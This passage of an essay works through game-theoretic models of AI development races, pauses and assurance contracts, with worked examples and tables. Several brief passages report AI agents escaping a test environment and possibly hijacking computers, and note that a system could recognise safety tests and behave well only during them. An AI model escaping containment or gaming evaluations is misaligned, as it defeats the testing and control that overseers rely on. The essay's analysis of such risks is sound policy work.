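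In later experiments, some groups avoided this failure. Andreas Blume and Andreas Ortmann (2007) let players announce their intended choices before each round, and these groups settled on much higher numbers than silent ones. Roberto Weber (2006) started with pairs and gradually added players who knew the group's record, and some of the groups of twelve kept their effort high. The groups of ten in Barrett and Dannenberg's threshold experiment could also make pledges, and nearly all of them succeeded when they knew the threshold. Developers can talk, so they are better placed than the silent students. But a student who undercut a cooperating group lost money, whereas a developer that undercuts a pause may win the race.

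### "Racing to the precipice", step by step

Developers also choose how careful to be while they race. *Racing to the precipice*, the 2013 model in which only the first powerful AI matters, shows how that choice depends on the number of teams. Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and picks a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

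A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team wins safely, where e measures the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 losing is as bad as a disaster. A large μ means that teams differ so much in ability that skimping on safety seldom changes who wins.

Suppose first that no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. All of them choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning is worth se more than letting another team win, so the expected gain is εse/μ. The expected cost is ε/n, because the team's extra carelessness matters only if it wins. The two balance when

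s = μ/(en),

or at complete safety if μ is at least en. The number of teams enters through the cost. A team with one chance in five of winning discounts the danger of its own system by four fifths, while the advantage it gains from skimping is as large as before.

If each team knows its own capability but not the others', more capable teams take more care because they expect to win anyway. A team with capability x chooses a level of care s = x/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1.

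If all capabilities are public, only the gap Δ between the two best teams matters. When the leader's safety is s, the second team can overtake it by choosing a safety level just below s − Δ. Winning that way is worth s − Δ to the second team, and staying behind is worth s(1 − e). The leader prevents this by setting its own safety at Δ/e, where the two values are equal, so a leader with a close rival chooses a safety level near zero.

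These formulas give the following probabilities of disaster for μ = 4.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 20% | 33% | 45% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 4% | 27% |

Adding teams increases the danger in every column. When capabilities are public, it does so by narrowing the gap between the best two teams, which averages μ/(n + 1), or 1.33 with two teams and 0.67 with five. Halving the enmity between teams reduces the danger more here than most other changes could, and the paper suggests building trust, sharing discoveries and merging teams.

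Extra teams can also make a race safer. If each team knows only its own capability and μ is 10, the risk is 1.3 per cent with two teams and 0.5 per cent with five. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and the most capable of five teams is seldom weak. When μ and e are both low, a race can also be safer if teams know each other's capabilities than if they know only their own.

Every team in the model has to build, so the model is more relevant to pacing than to a pause. Capability is also fixed in the model, although real developers raise theirs by buying chips and hiring researchers.

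### How much luck the race contains

The most doubtful assumption is that the team with the best score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, keep the rest of the model for two states and add luck. State i's score is its capability minus its safety, kᵢ, and it wins with probability

exp(mkᵢ)/[exp(mkᵢ) + exp(mkⱼ)].

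The number m, called decisiveness, determines how much a small lead raises the chance of winning. A lead of 0.2 gives a 55 per cent chance of winning if m is 1, 77 per cent if m is 6 and 98 per cent if m is 20.

More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting corners on safety is more likely to change the result. Decisiveness also determines whether it is safer for states to know each other's capabilities. States compete less when they learn they are far apart, but cut safety drastically when they learn they are close. In the paper's main comparison, the second effect is larger only when decisiveness (m) is above 6, so public knowledge is safer in any race where luck plays a large part.

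Some of their historical cases fit better than others. The United States did not hurry its satellite programme until the Soviet Union's launch of Sputnik in October 1957 showed how close the race was. It put its first satellite in orbit four months later. South Africa built nuclear weapons in secret without setting off a similar race.

In the missile race of the same years, learning the truth about its rival did little to slow the United States, though the race is supposed to show the benefit of openness. The United States had rushed to build intercontinental missiles because it falsely believed it was far behind the Soviet Union. In 1961 it learned that it had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4, but it went on to build more than 1,000 by 1965.

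AI companies compete largely in the open, and published test scores show several of them within months of each other. By this theory, competing this way is dangerous if a few weeks' lead decides the outcome and fairly harmless otherwise. The theory also gives reason for concern if a loser's system can cause a disaster too, because a rival's carelessness can then ruin even a careful state. Each state therefore gets only part of the benefit of its own care, and both choose less safety.

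### When speed is worth the risk

Careless racing is not always a collective mistake. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race of many rounds in which a safe developer moves at speed 1 and an unsafe one moves at a higher speed s but loses everything with probability p. Developers copy whichever strategy has been doing better instead of calculating the best one, and the model tracks which strategy takes over.

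If all developers are unsafe, they reach the final prize s times as fast but lose it with probability p. When that prize is close and dwarfs the income along the way, they would do better if all were safe whenever (1 − p)s is below 1, which means p > 1 − 1/s. But safe behaviour then spreads by imitation only when p > 1 − 1/(3s). If being unsafe makes developers 1.5 times as fast, the two thresholds are 33 and 78 per cent.

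| Risk of a setback, for s = 1.5 | Better for the developers as a group | What spreads |
|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| 33–78% | Safe | Unsafe |
| Above 78% | Safe | Safe |

According to Han and colleagues, only the middle range needs regulation, and rules in the lowest range would give up benefits without any gain. In the middle range, with these payoffs, a developer whose rival is safe still gains by being unsafe up to a risk of 67 per cent, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma between 33 and 67 per cent and a stag hunt above that. Just above 67 per cent, a developer must be very confident that its rival will be safe before safety is the better choice, but at 78 per cent even odds are enough.

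With more than two teams, the middle range grows and the top one disappears, because a larger group is more likely to include an unsafe team that wins the race. Suppose a developer has five rivals and thinks each is as likely to be safe as unsafe. With the same payoffs, it should be safe only if the risk of a setback is above 99 per cent.

The lowest range should not reassure us about superintelligence. In this model, developers who suffer a setback lose the payoffs they have built up. The results hold if racers share that loss, but a catastrophe that also kills people outside the race would make universal safety worthwhile at a far smaller risk than 33 per cent. The result applies better to ordinary commercial products, where a failure mainly hurts the company that sold them. If the prize is far away and steady income matters more, safe strategies do well without regulation, and developers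 as a group may even gain from more risk-taking.

### A crowded industry

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Speed raises a firm's chance of reaching artificial general intelligence first, while safety lowers the probability of "doom" but delays arrival. If more firms share the same total resources, each devotes a larger fraction of its own to speed, so the technology arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

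Reaching artificial general intelligence has a positive expected value for the firm that gets there only if the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level the expected value is negative, but firms still race, as in Tan's suicide region. A firm that dropped out would not escape a catastrophe, so it "may as well participate", as Dziuda put it in an account by the Harris School of Public Policy (2026).

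Suppose that winning safely is worth 10 to a firm, losing to a safe winner is worth −10, and a catastrophe is worth −90. Suppose also that competition raises the winner's risk of catastrophe from 6 per cent with two firms to 15 per cent with six. The expected value of finishing first is then 4 with two firms and −5 with six. But no firm drops out of the six-firm race, because the expected value of finishing behind another firm is −22.

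All six firms would prefer that nobody built the system, yet a complete halt might still not hold. If the other five stopped, the remaining firm could take its time. If it cut its risk to 3 per cent, building alone would be worth 7, and it would want to defect. The danger that makes a race worse than a halt comes partly from the number of firms racing, so it would deter a lone defector much less than a firm with many rivals.

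In the model, more resources per firm, such as computing power, always bring the technology sooner. They also make it safer when the number of firms is below the critical level, because firms spend more on safety as well as on capability, but above that level they make it more dangerous. A cap on chips would therefore delay the technology in either case, but with few firms it could make the eventual system less safe. Dziuda prefers to limit the number of competitors and then support those that remain.

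Mergers reduce the danger for the same reason that new entrants increase it. They would also leave a handful of people in charge of a very powerful technology, a drawback that is not included in a model of speed and safety. A public project that puts safety ahead of speed can help too, even though it adds a competitor, because private firms respond by becoming more cautious themselves. A credible commitment by one firm to develop more slowly can also help. These results depend on rivals being able to choose how fast they develop. If a rival could only build or not build, one firm's caution would give it no reason to stop.

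Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also suggest why company heads ask for regulation while spending billions on the race. Common rules reduce the pressure on each firm to give up safety to keep pace, and can leave all of them better off. This only partly answers David Sacks's charge that such appeals are a bid for regulatory capture. In this model, a rule that keeps out new competitors would make the race safer and also protect the incumbents' profits, so a sincere company and a cynical one might lobby for the same law. The details of the law, especially whether it burdens the leading companies, would be better evidence of a company's motives than the appeal itself.

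### Leaders, laggards and the temptation to catch up

Developers in a real race know roughly who is ahead, and their position may affect how much risk they take. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 338 people played the role of companies in two-player races. In each round, each player chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and earned them more points immediately. Races lasted nine rounds on average. The player who had gone further at the end won 100 points, far more than players earned from the rounds themselves.

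A winner could still lose everything. The probability of this rose with the winner's share of Unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group. Even in the 90 per cent group, a player who chose Unsafe once in nine rounds ran only a 10 per cent risk and would beat a rival who always played Safe. The temptation to choose Unsafe was therefore strong in every group, and people did so often.

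The experiment did not confirm its hypotheses. Players took no fewer risks when the maximum was 90 per cent than when it was 60, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. The findings about the race come from a later search through the data. The clearest is that players copied their rivals. For a player who was level with the rival and had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe next were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe.

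The evidence for the title is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step of lead reduced a player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter, but the result was barely significant. When a player had just chosen Unsafe and their rival had chosen Safe, the estimated effect was slightly in the opposite direction. The experiment supports the idea that recklessness spreads from one competitor to another. But a setback hurt only the player who suffered it, so the experiment cannot show how people behave when their recklessness might kill everyone.

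Theory suggests that the most dangerous laggard is one with a fair chance of winning. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that learn about a technology over time and can deploy it before they understand it. A state's payoff falls by e, which again stands for enmity, if its rival wins, and both states' payoffs fall by 1 if there is a disaster.

Suppose, to simplify, that the laggard will certainly lose if it waits, and that deploying now gives it a 30 per cent chance of winning and a 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster. If e is 0.8, winning is 0.8 better than losing, and a disaster is only 0.2 worse than losing. The expected gain from deploying is 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 and the expected loss is 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, so it deploys. If e is 0.2, the gain is 0.06 and the loss is 0.08, so it waits. It also waits if e is 0.8 but its chance of winning is only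 2 per cent, because the gain is then 0.016, less than the loss of 0.02.

A race with a clear leader can be safer or more dangerous than a close one. When enmity is high and the laggard is capable, danger falls as the laggard catches up, because it can then compete using technology it understands better. When enmity is moderate or the laggard has little hope of winning, danger rises as the laggard catches up. A leader that fears a desperate laggard will cause a disaster may also deploy early to end the race. With three states and intermediate enmity, the safest arrangement can be two leaders and one laggard.

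Better safety technology can backfire in the same model. In one example with e at 0.3, both states deploy their most powerful version at every stage if the risk of doing so is below about 17 per cent. Above about 20 per cent, both wait for more knowledge. An invention that cut the risk from 21 to 16 per cent would therefore make the race more dangerous. Only a larger improvement, or one that arrived when both states were already deploying their most powerful versions, would clearly help.

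Basing policy on narrowing or widening the gap between states in the race would be rash, because an outsider would have to know the enmity between them and the laggard's true chances. Stafford and colleagues are also cautious about this. In their model, lowering enmity never increases the danger, so it is a safer aim for anyone unsure of the other numbers.

### Should the follower pause first?

People usually assume that the leader has to slow down first because it has time to spare, but there is also an argument for starting with the follower. A follower that cannot win has no lead to give up, so it loses nothing by stopping. If its pursuit is what makes the leader hurry, stopping also lets the leader take more care.

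The public-information case of *Racing to the precipice* shows how large the effect could be. If e is 0.5 and the second and third teams are 0.2 and 0.4 behind the leader, the leader sets its safety at 0.2/0.5, or 40 per cent, which leaves a 60 per cent risk of disaster. If the second team withdraws, the leader competes only with the third and raises its safety to 80 per cent. Withdrawing also doubles the second team's own expected payoff, from 0.2 to 0.4.

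The argument depends on several assumptions. If luck affects the race, a follower who withdraws gives up a real chance of winning. A company three months behind also sells many products, so second place has some value. If e is 1, the follower regards the leader's victory as no better than a disaster and gains nothing by making it safer. The leader also has to notice the withdrawal, believe it will last and spend the extra time on safety. The other followers matter as much as the first. If the third team were only 0.25 behind, the second team's withdrawal would raise the leader's safety only from 40 to 50 per cent.

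Compensation could make the offer more attractive. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which promotes civilian nuclear technology and checks that states do not divert it to weapons. Such a pact can hold without outside enforcement, but when the rewards of being first are high, it works only if the gap between the two sides is neither too large nor so small that the laggard has too much to give up.

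### The pull of the least worried developer

Developers differ in how dangerous they think the technology is, and one that sees little danger can keep rivals racing even if they are more worried. A larger group is more likely to include such a developer, and the unilateralist's curse suggests that this developer has probably underestimated the danger.

Shared evidence would bring the estimates closer together. But even developers that agree on the danger may not respond cautiously. Tan cites work by Growiec and Prettner (2025) in which a higher risk of extinction makes people more impatient, and so less willing to invest in reducing that risk.

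A team that underestimates the risk of disaster can do damage without finishing first. In the race from which the second team has withdrawn, the leader is at 80 per cent safety and the third team is 0.4 behind, so the third team could overtake with a safety level just under 40 per cent. The true risk of disaster would then be 60 per cent. If the third team believes every risk of disaster is a fifth smaller than it is, it would estimate this one at 48 per cent and value winning at 0.52, compared with 0.42 for staying behind.

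The leader can remove that temptation only by cutting its own safety to 55 per cent. It knows the true danger but does so because a more reckless team would otherwise win. The risk of disaster rises from 20 to 45 per cent, even though the team that misjudged the danger stays in third place. Correcting that team's estimate would bring the leader's safety back to 80 per cent, but alarming the leader further would change nothing.

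## What a pause changes, and when it backfires

Rivals can see a pause and respond to it. A developer can slow down, watch its rivals for a few months and speed up again if they do not follow, whereas in a one-shot game it would have to guess what they will do. Being able to reverse course makes a pause less risky to try, though the pause also gives rivals time to catch up. Whether it leaves everyone safer depends on what happens during it to safety research, computer hardware and the developers who do not join.

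### Firms that can change speed

Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* models two firms that both face disaster if the leader's capability passes a safety threshold. Each firm can choose a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing) and change it at any time. The threshold rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1, so a firm that starts level with it and moves at speed g runs no risk.

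A firm's profit grows with its own capability at a rate α and shrinks with its rival's at a rate β. If α is 2 and β is 1, a firm that advances by 0.1 raises its profit by about 22 per cent, and the same advance by its rival lowers the first firm's profit by about 10 per cent. If both advance by 0.1, both earn about 11 per cent more, so progress is profitable even when neither firm gains on the other.

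Danger can grow as the leader moves further above the threshold, so Fudenberg and Koh summarise it in one number, the effective hazard. This is the constant rate of disaster that would make endless racing worth as much to the firms as it is under the actual rate. A constant rate of 0.9, for example, means a 59 per cent chance of disaster within one unit of time.

### Three levels of danger

Suppose that the two firms are level with each other and with the safety threshold. If both race, their profits grow at the rate α − β, but the hazard h offsets some of that growth because a disaster would end the profits. If both pace at speed g, profits grow at only g(α − β), without risk. Pacing is better for both firms when

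h > (1 − g)(α − β).

Below this cutoff the firms race, and neither would want an agreement to slow down.

A second cutoff applies to a leader whose rival will race whatever happens. If the leader moves at the safe speed until the rival catches up, its profit changes at the rate gα − β, free of risk. If it races, the rate is α − β − h. Slowing down is better when

h > (1 − g)α.

Above this second cutoff, a leader would slow down even if its rival never did, so pacing can last but universal racing cannot. Between the two cutoffs, either outcome can last, as in a stag hunt.

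In Fudenberg and Koh's worked case, α is 2, β is 1 and g is 1/2, which puts the cutoffs at 0.5 and 1. The effective hazard is 0.9, the leader is at the safety threshold, and the follower is 0.1 behind. The table shows the leader's expected payoff as a multiple of its initial rate of profit. The rows for hazards of 0.3 and 1.2 apply the same formulas to the other two regions.

| Effective hazard | Leader races | Leader slows until caught, then both race | Leader slows until caught, then both pace |
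|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.4348 | 0.3890 | 0.3699 |
| 0.9 | 0.3448 | 0.3396 | 0.3699 |
| 1.2 | 0.3125 | 0.3219 | 0.3699 |

At a hazard of 0.9, slowing down when the rival is determined to race yields the leader 0.3396, compared with 0.3448 for racing, so the leader does better to race. But slowing down loses only 1.5 per cent, and the leader would gain 7 per cent if the rival slowed down too. It should therefore try slowing down if it thinks the rival is more than 17 per cent likely to do the same. In the weapons example, a country had to be 90 per cent sure of its neighbour. The leader needs much less assurance here because it can see how the rival responds and start racing again, having lost only its lead.

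A larger lead gives the leader less reason to wait. If the follower were more than about 0.29 behind, the leader would do better to race than to wait at the safe speed, even if the follower were certain to pace after catching up.

Restraint can also come too late. Systems already above the threshold remain dangerous during a pause, so firms bear both the risk and the lost growth while safety knowledge catches up. With a constant hazard of 0.9 and the other numbers unchanged, two level firms would wait only if they were less than about 0.06 above the threshold. If they were further above it, they would keep racing, even though both would have preferred to pace from the start.

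Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain. Raising g from 0.5 to 0.8 lowers the cutoffs to 0.2 and 0.4. It may also lower the effective hazard, but by a smaller proportion. Pacing is usually easier to sustain when firms are patient too, but the firms in the worked case are very impatient, valuing a profit one unit of time away at 5 per cent of the same profit today.

### When firms can hide their progress

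AI companies have internal models that their rivals cannot see. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a fixed delay between developing a model and deploying it. Until deployment, the model earns nothing, poses no danger and stays hidden from the other firm. A firm that has promised to pace can therefore race unseen for the length of the delay. The rival will race too once it finds out, but the cheater keeps the lead it has built.

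With a constant hazard of 0.9, permanent pacing is worth 0.400 to each firm. Cheating is worth 0.372 if the delay is 0.2 units of time and 0.410 if it is 1 unit. The two options are worth the same at a delay of about 0.61, and pacing collapses beyond that. If the hazard is 0.6, pacing collapses at a delay of only 0.09, so secrecy is most damaging when the danger is barely large enough to make restraint worthwhile. If the effective hazard is above the upper cutoff, pacing can survive any delay. Between the cutoffs, outside evaluators working inside the companies could help by revealing progress before deployment.

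Faster detection does not always help, as Fudenberg and Koh show in *Racing to Ruin* (2026), a companion paper about firms that cannot restart once they have stopped. Each firm learns that the other has stopped only after a random delay. In the paper's numerical example, firms discount future profits by 10 per cent a year, and racing exposes them to an average of one disaster a year. If each firm is sure that the other is rational, they can keep racing forever only if news of a stop takes more than 15 years on average to arrive.

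The result changes if each firm suspects the other may be a fanatic who will never stop. Suppose each thinks there is about an 8 per cent chance that its rival is reasonable. If news that a firm has stopped takes more than 2.3 years on average to reach its rival, two reasonable firms can still both stop on an agreed date, though they may also race. If it takes between seven months and 2.3 years, they always race. Each would rather keep going until it sees that the other has stopped, and it loses little by waiting because the news arrives fairly quickly. If the news takes less than seven months, stopping first becomes worthwhile because a reasonable rival will soon follow. These figures depend on an extreme level of danger, but the mechanism is plausible. A moderate improvement in monitoring may encourage each side to wait for the other to stop first.

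*Racing to Ruin* also assumes that stopping ends the danger. If existing systems remain risky, a firm stops only when the growth in the hazard, divided by the sum of the discount rate and the hazard, exceeds the growth in its profits. Suppose that racing raises profits by 50 per cent a year and the hazard by 0.12 a year, with a discount rate of 0.1. At a hazard of 0.1 the ratio is 0.6, so the firm stops. At a hazard of 0.4 the ratio is only 0.24, so the firm races on, because the greater danger leaves it less future profit to protect.

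### Beyond two firms

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* has two firms, no newcomers, and a safety threshold that rises at the same speed, g, whatever the firms do. In a real pause, g would rise if companies moved staff and computers to safety work, and fall if the pause deprived safety researchers of money or of models to study. With α and β as before and a constant hazard of 0.9, pacing cannot last once g is below 0.1, because the lower cutoff is then above 0.9.

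A newcomer could overtake two firms that were pacing and expose both to disaster. Fudenberg and Koh note in *Racing to Ruin* that part of their argument extends to any number of firms, but only if each can see immediately when another stops. The firms in both papers also ignore losses to anyone else. At a hazard of 0.3, the two firms in the table do better by racing, but people outside the industry, who would share in the disaster but get few of the profits, could reasonably want them to stop.

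### The jump after a pause

*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* notes that people who think it's silly to worry about losing control of AI will also think it's silly to make sacrifices to restrain its development. The harder objections come from people who accept the danger but doubt that a pause would reduce it.

One concern is "overhang", a stock of unused hardware and ideas that builds up during a ban on training more capable systems. If a given budget buys twice as much computing power each year, it will buy 32 times as much after a five-year ban. Capability might then leap back to its earlier trend. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* describes two extremes, one in which developers catch up completely with that trend and one in which they resume at the old rate and stay behind it for good. It says the truth is probably somewhere in between.

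Suppose capability and safety knowledge both start at 100 points, and capability normally rises by 10 points a year and safety knowledge by 6. Developers stop raising capability for two years. The table shows both levels one year after they resume.

| | Capability | Safety knowledge | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pause | 130 | 118 | 12 |
| Pause, then the old rate | 110 | 118 | −8 |
| Pause, then full catch-up | 130 | 118 | 12 |
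| The same, with safety work at half speed during the pause | 130 | 112 | 18 |

Full catch-up cancels the gain from the pause, but by itself it leaves the gap no wider than it would have been without a pause, and the world has had two safer years. The pause backfires if safety work slows down too, as in the last row. It could also backfire if the leap itself is dangerous, because capability rises by 30 points in one year instead of three, which gives developers and the public a third of the time to find out what goes wrong at each level.

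There is little evidence that such leaps happen. *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* looked for precedents and found none. *Against “argument from overhang risk”* adds that a pause would slow research, infrastructure investment and the arrival of new people, so developers would still face bottlenecks when it ended. This reply is more convincing for a long or open-ended pause. If companies knew that training would resume in a year, they would have good reason to keep buying chips and prepare their plans. They could also use existing AI systems to look for better training methods, unless the agreement forbade it.

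Governments could limit the jump by lifting the restrictions gradually. In the example, a rule that limited capability growth to 15 points in the first year would put capability at 115, still below the 118 points of safety knowledge.

### Who carries on

A pause that covers only the leading developers gives the rest a chance to overtake them. If a developer outside the pause is four months behind and keeps up its pace, it catches up four months into a one-year pause and leads for the remaining eight. It may slow down once it catches up, because it has nobody left to copy. But if the leaders were the more careful developers, they will have lost the lead to a less careful one.

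Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, lists many ways a pause could go wrong. Work might continue in secret or move to less cooperative states. A national security exemption could shift it from companies to the military, with less openness and perhaps less competent safety work. Strict enough enforcement would close these gaps but could itself become oppressive. Bostrom sees more promise in a narrower agreement if the United States and China are equally advanced when dangerous systems come within reach. Both would suspend large training runs for a limited period, and inspectors would confirm that their biggest data centres were idle.

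How much developers outside the pause matter depends on what they can build before it ends. Several developers two years behind are no reason to reject a six-month pause, but one capable developer four months behind could defeat most of its purpose.

### Could any rational state agree?

An online post from February 2026 goes further, arguing that no rational state could accept a pause, however dangerous it thought superintelligence was. In repeated games, the threat of later retaliation deters players from cheating, but the first state to pass some level of AI capability could win permanently and never face retaliation. Nobody could detect the attempt in time, because a secret project would look like ordinary research until it succeeded. The post concludes that a state that cannot rule out cheating by others should cheat first, since it would regret losing everything far more than breaking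 an agreement.

The point about retaliation is partly right. The difficulty is that a decisive winner could prevent the others from punishing it, not that the race will end some day. Suppose that in each round both sides get 3 if they hold back and 2 if they race, and a lone racer gets 4. If the other side responds to cheating by racing from then on, the cheater gains 1 once and loses 1 in every later round, so holding back is at least as good as cheating when the chance of another round is at least one half. A game with a 10 per cent chance of ending each year is certain to end eventually, but cooperation can last until it does.

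The point about regret fails if the winner may lose control of its system, as a reader pointed out in reply. The argument uses minimax regret, which selects the action whose worst possible regret is smallest. With the earlier payoffs of 10 for winning, −10 for losing and −90 for a catastrophe, holding back has a regret of 10 if the system turns out to be controllable, whether or not the rival built one. If the system is uncontrollable and the rival held back, building it has a regret of 90. Under this rule, a state should therefore hold back. The author conceded that this possibility turns the prize into a lottery, but maintained that a pause could not work because nobody could verify it.

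The same reader suggested that a ban on the most advanced chip factories and on giant data centres would make a pause verifiable. The author answered that the danger depends on a system's capability, and that better algorithms might reach a dangerous level with less computing power. This is a serious problem for a long pause, which gives algorithms years to improve, but a smaller one for a pause of a few months. The author also expected the cheaters to be the most reckless developers. Fudenberg and Koh show that restraint can survive some hidden progress, but the cheater in their model wins only extra profits. If it could win permanent control, the others would need to detect the cheating much sooner.

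### Why 2026 and not 2023?

A pause is useful only if researchers can learn something during it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei argues that slowing down "made little sense" when people first called for it in 2023, because models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone in a serious way. He compares studying their alignment to "trying to study the psychology of humans by performing experiments on bacteria". He says current models are a rich source of evidence about what goes wrong and how to prevent it.

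Amodei also thinks the time left for such work is short. Since the summer of 2026, AI systems have been speeding up the development of their successors. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents like the one that escaped at OpenAI, but more capable, could hijack enough computers to take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. His company was building models the whole time he thought a pause was pointless, so the argument serves his interests. It is still sound as far as it goes, since researchers can't observe a behaviour that no existing system shows.

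Bostrom's reasoning favours pausing late, when developers have a system capable of superintelligence but have not yet put it to general use. He expects a "safety windfall" at that stage, because developers could examine the actual system and use its abilities to speed up safety research. He assumes safety progress would be very rapid for a few weeks or months, fast for about a year and moderate for several years, with very little after that. On these assumptions, it is often best to develop the system quickly and then pause for a few months or years before deploying it, a policy he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

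The windfall is a guess about systems that nobody has built yet, and a late pause has two weaknesses. First, a developer would have to leave the most valuable machine in the world unused while rivals caught up. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, firms already far above the safety threshold refuse to wait. Second, a system can do harm before anyone deploys it, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke out of a test environment. A pause that begins after developers have built the dangerous system therefore works only if they can contain it.

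Starting too early also has a drawback. Bostrom warns that people who sit through a pointless pause will be less willing to accept another when it could help. If developers paced their work from now on and saved a full stop for the most dangerous stage, they would not have to depend on a single well-timed pause, but they would have to cooperate for longer.

### What delay costs

Delay also postpones the benefits of AI, including cures for people who will otherwise die. About 170,000 people die every day. Bostrom assumes that the average person now has 40 years left to live and would have about 1,400 if a safe superintelligence reduced everyone's risk of death to that of a healthy 20-year-old. If the only choice were to launch it now or never, launching would raise life expectancy as long as the risk of it killing everyone was below 97 per cent.

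Developers can also launch later, when the risk is lower. If p is the risk today, r the rate at which safety work reduces it, and m₀ and m₁ the yearly risks of death before and after a successful launch (1/40 and 1/1,400), the delay that maximises life expectancy is

(1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)],

or zero if this is negative. It gives the following results.

| Risk today | Safety work cuts the risk by 10% a year | By 50% a year |
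|---|---|---|
| 10% | No delay | 1.6 years |
| 20% | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |

In the 20 per cent row, a year of waiting lowers a person's chance of being saved by 2 percentage points, because they have a 2.5 per cent chance of dying that year and a launch would have had an 80 per cent chance of saving them. A year of safety work that cuts the risk by a tenth raises their chance by about the same amount. If safety work cut the risk by only 1 per cent a year, it would not be worth waiting for in any of the three cases.

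Bostrom's figure of 2.5 per cent exaggerates the harm of a short delay. He gives everyone the same risk of death every year, but most people are young and will die decades from now. About 170,000 people die each day, or about 62 million a year, which is 0.76 per cent of a world population of roughly 8.2 billion. With that rate, the same calculation raises the best delay in the 20 per cent case from eight months to about 11 years, by which time the risk has fallen to 6 per cent.

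The calculation also counts only people alive today. Extinction would prevent all future generations too, and Bostrom showed in 2003 that even very long delays can be worthwhile if those generations get full weight. He acknowledges that most people would refuse a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately. Allowing for this caution lengthens the recommended delays somewhat, while assuming a much better quality of life after a successful launch shortens them.

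Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, reads Bostrom's paper as a case for rushing and calls that position "abhorrent". Bostrom argues that older people generally have more reason to hurry, yet Haggstrom, who is 58, worries that AI will kill him before he turns 65. Bostrom says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. But it does show that a pause has victims, so its supporters need some estimate of how much each year would improve safety. Based on the crude death rate, a one-year pause that reduces the risk of extinction by about three quarters of a percentage point would save more lives than are lost to the delay, even if superintelligence would have prevented every death that year.

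### How a pause ends

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* models a pause that ends automatically once safety knowledge catches up. Firms that are a distance D above the safety threshold wait for a time D/g, where g is the rate at which safety knowledge grows, and then advance at the safe speed. Nobody can measure D for real systems, so a real pause needs another rule for when to end.

A fixed end date is easy to understand and hard to extend, but it may arrive before the research is finished. A safety standard ties the end of the pause to safety itself, but developers might never meet it. If they had to prove that a system was not hiding its intentions, the pause could last for decades. Bostrom worries that a brief moratorium could become a permanent ban, because each time it was due to end, the people in charge could decide that it was too soon, particularly if they were healthy enough to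 wait. He thinks competition would probably prevent this if there were several independent developers. The danger is greater under a single global authority, which is also the best arrangement for keeping outsiders from catching up.

Tests can inform the decision, but they resolve less uncertainty than they seem to. In one of Bostrom's models, a system's true risk is equally likely to be any of seven values from 1 to 99 per cent, and the system fails each test with a probability equal to that risk. The average risk is 50 per cent before any tests. If the system does not change, the average falls to 20 per cent after one pass, 12 per cent after two and 6 per cent after five. The first few tests expose the very dangerous systems, but it takes many more to tell a 5 per cent risk from a 1 per cent risk. A system that recognised the tests and behaved well only during them could pass every one.

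These rules can make up for each other's weaknesses. A fixed term that expires unless the members renew it guards against an accidental permanent ban, and an agreed safety standard gives them a basis for deciding whether to renew it.

A successful pause may become less stable as it nears its end. With the payoffs used above, the race is a stag hunt at a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe but a prisoner's dilemma at 5 per cent. If safety research brought the risk down that far, the remaining danger would no longer deter either side from resuming first. Each would gain by doing so, although both would still lose from an open race. The members would therefore do well to agree on when and how fast to resume while they are all still afraid to go first.

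## Slowing alone, and promising to slow if others do

Even if all developers would prefer a joint slowdown, they still have to start one. A developer can slow down regardless of what the others do, promise to slow down if the others do, or sign an assurance contract, which is an agreement that takes effect only when enough developers have joined.

### Three ways to hold back

Suppose that each of six developers loses 10 units by holding back. Each of the six gains 30 units from the added safety if at least five hold back, and nothing otherwise. A developer that holds back unconditionally ends up 20 units ahead if at least four of the others also hold back, and loses 10 otherwise.

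A simple conditional promise avoids that loss but may achieve nothing. If each of the six developers promises to stop once four others have stopped, all six can keep their promises without anyone stopping, because each is waiting for others to stop first.

An assurance contract solves this by making each developer's promise depend on whether the others have signed, instead of what they have already done. Each developer promises to slow down from a certain date if at least five sign, and is not bound if fewer do. Many crowdfunding sites work this way, charging backers only if a project reaches its target.

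The table shows one developer's payoff, depending on how many of the other five take part.

| Others taking part | Stops unconditionally | Signs the contract | Presses ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | −10 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| 5 | 20 | 20 | 30 |

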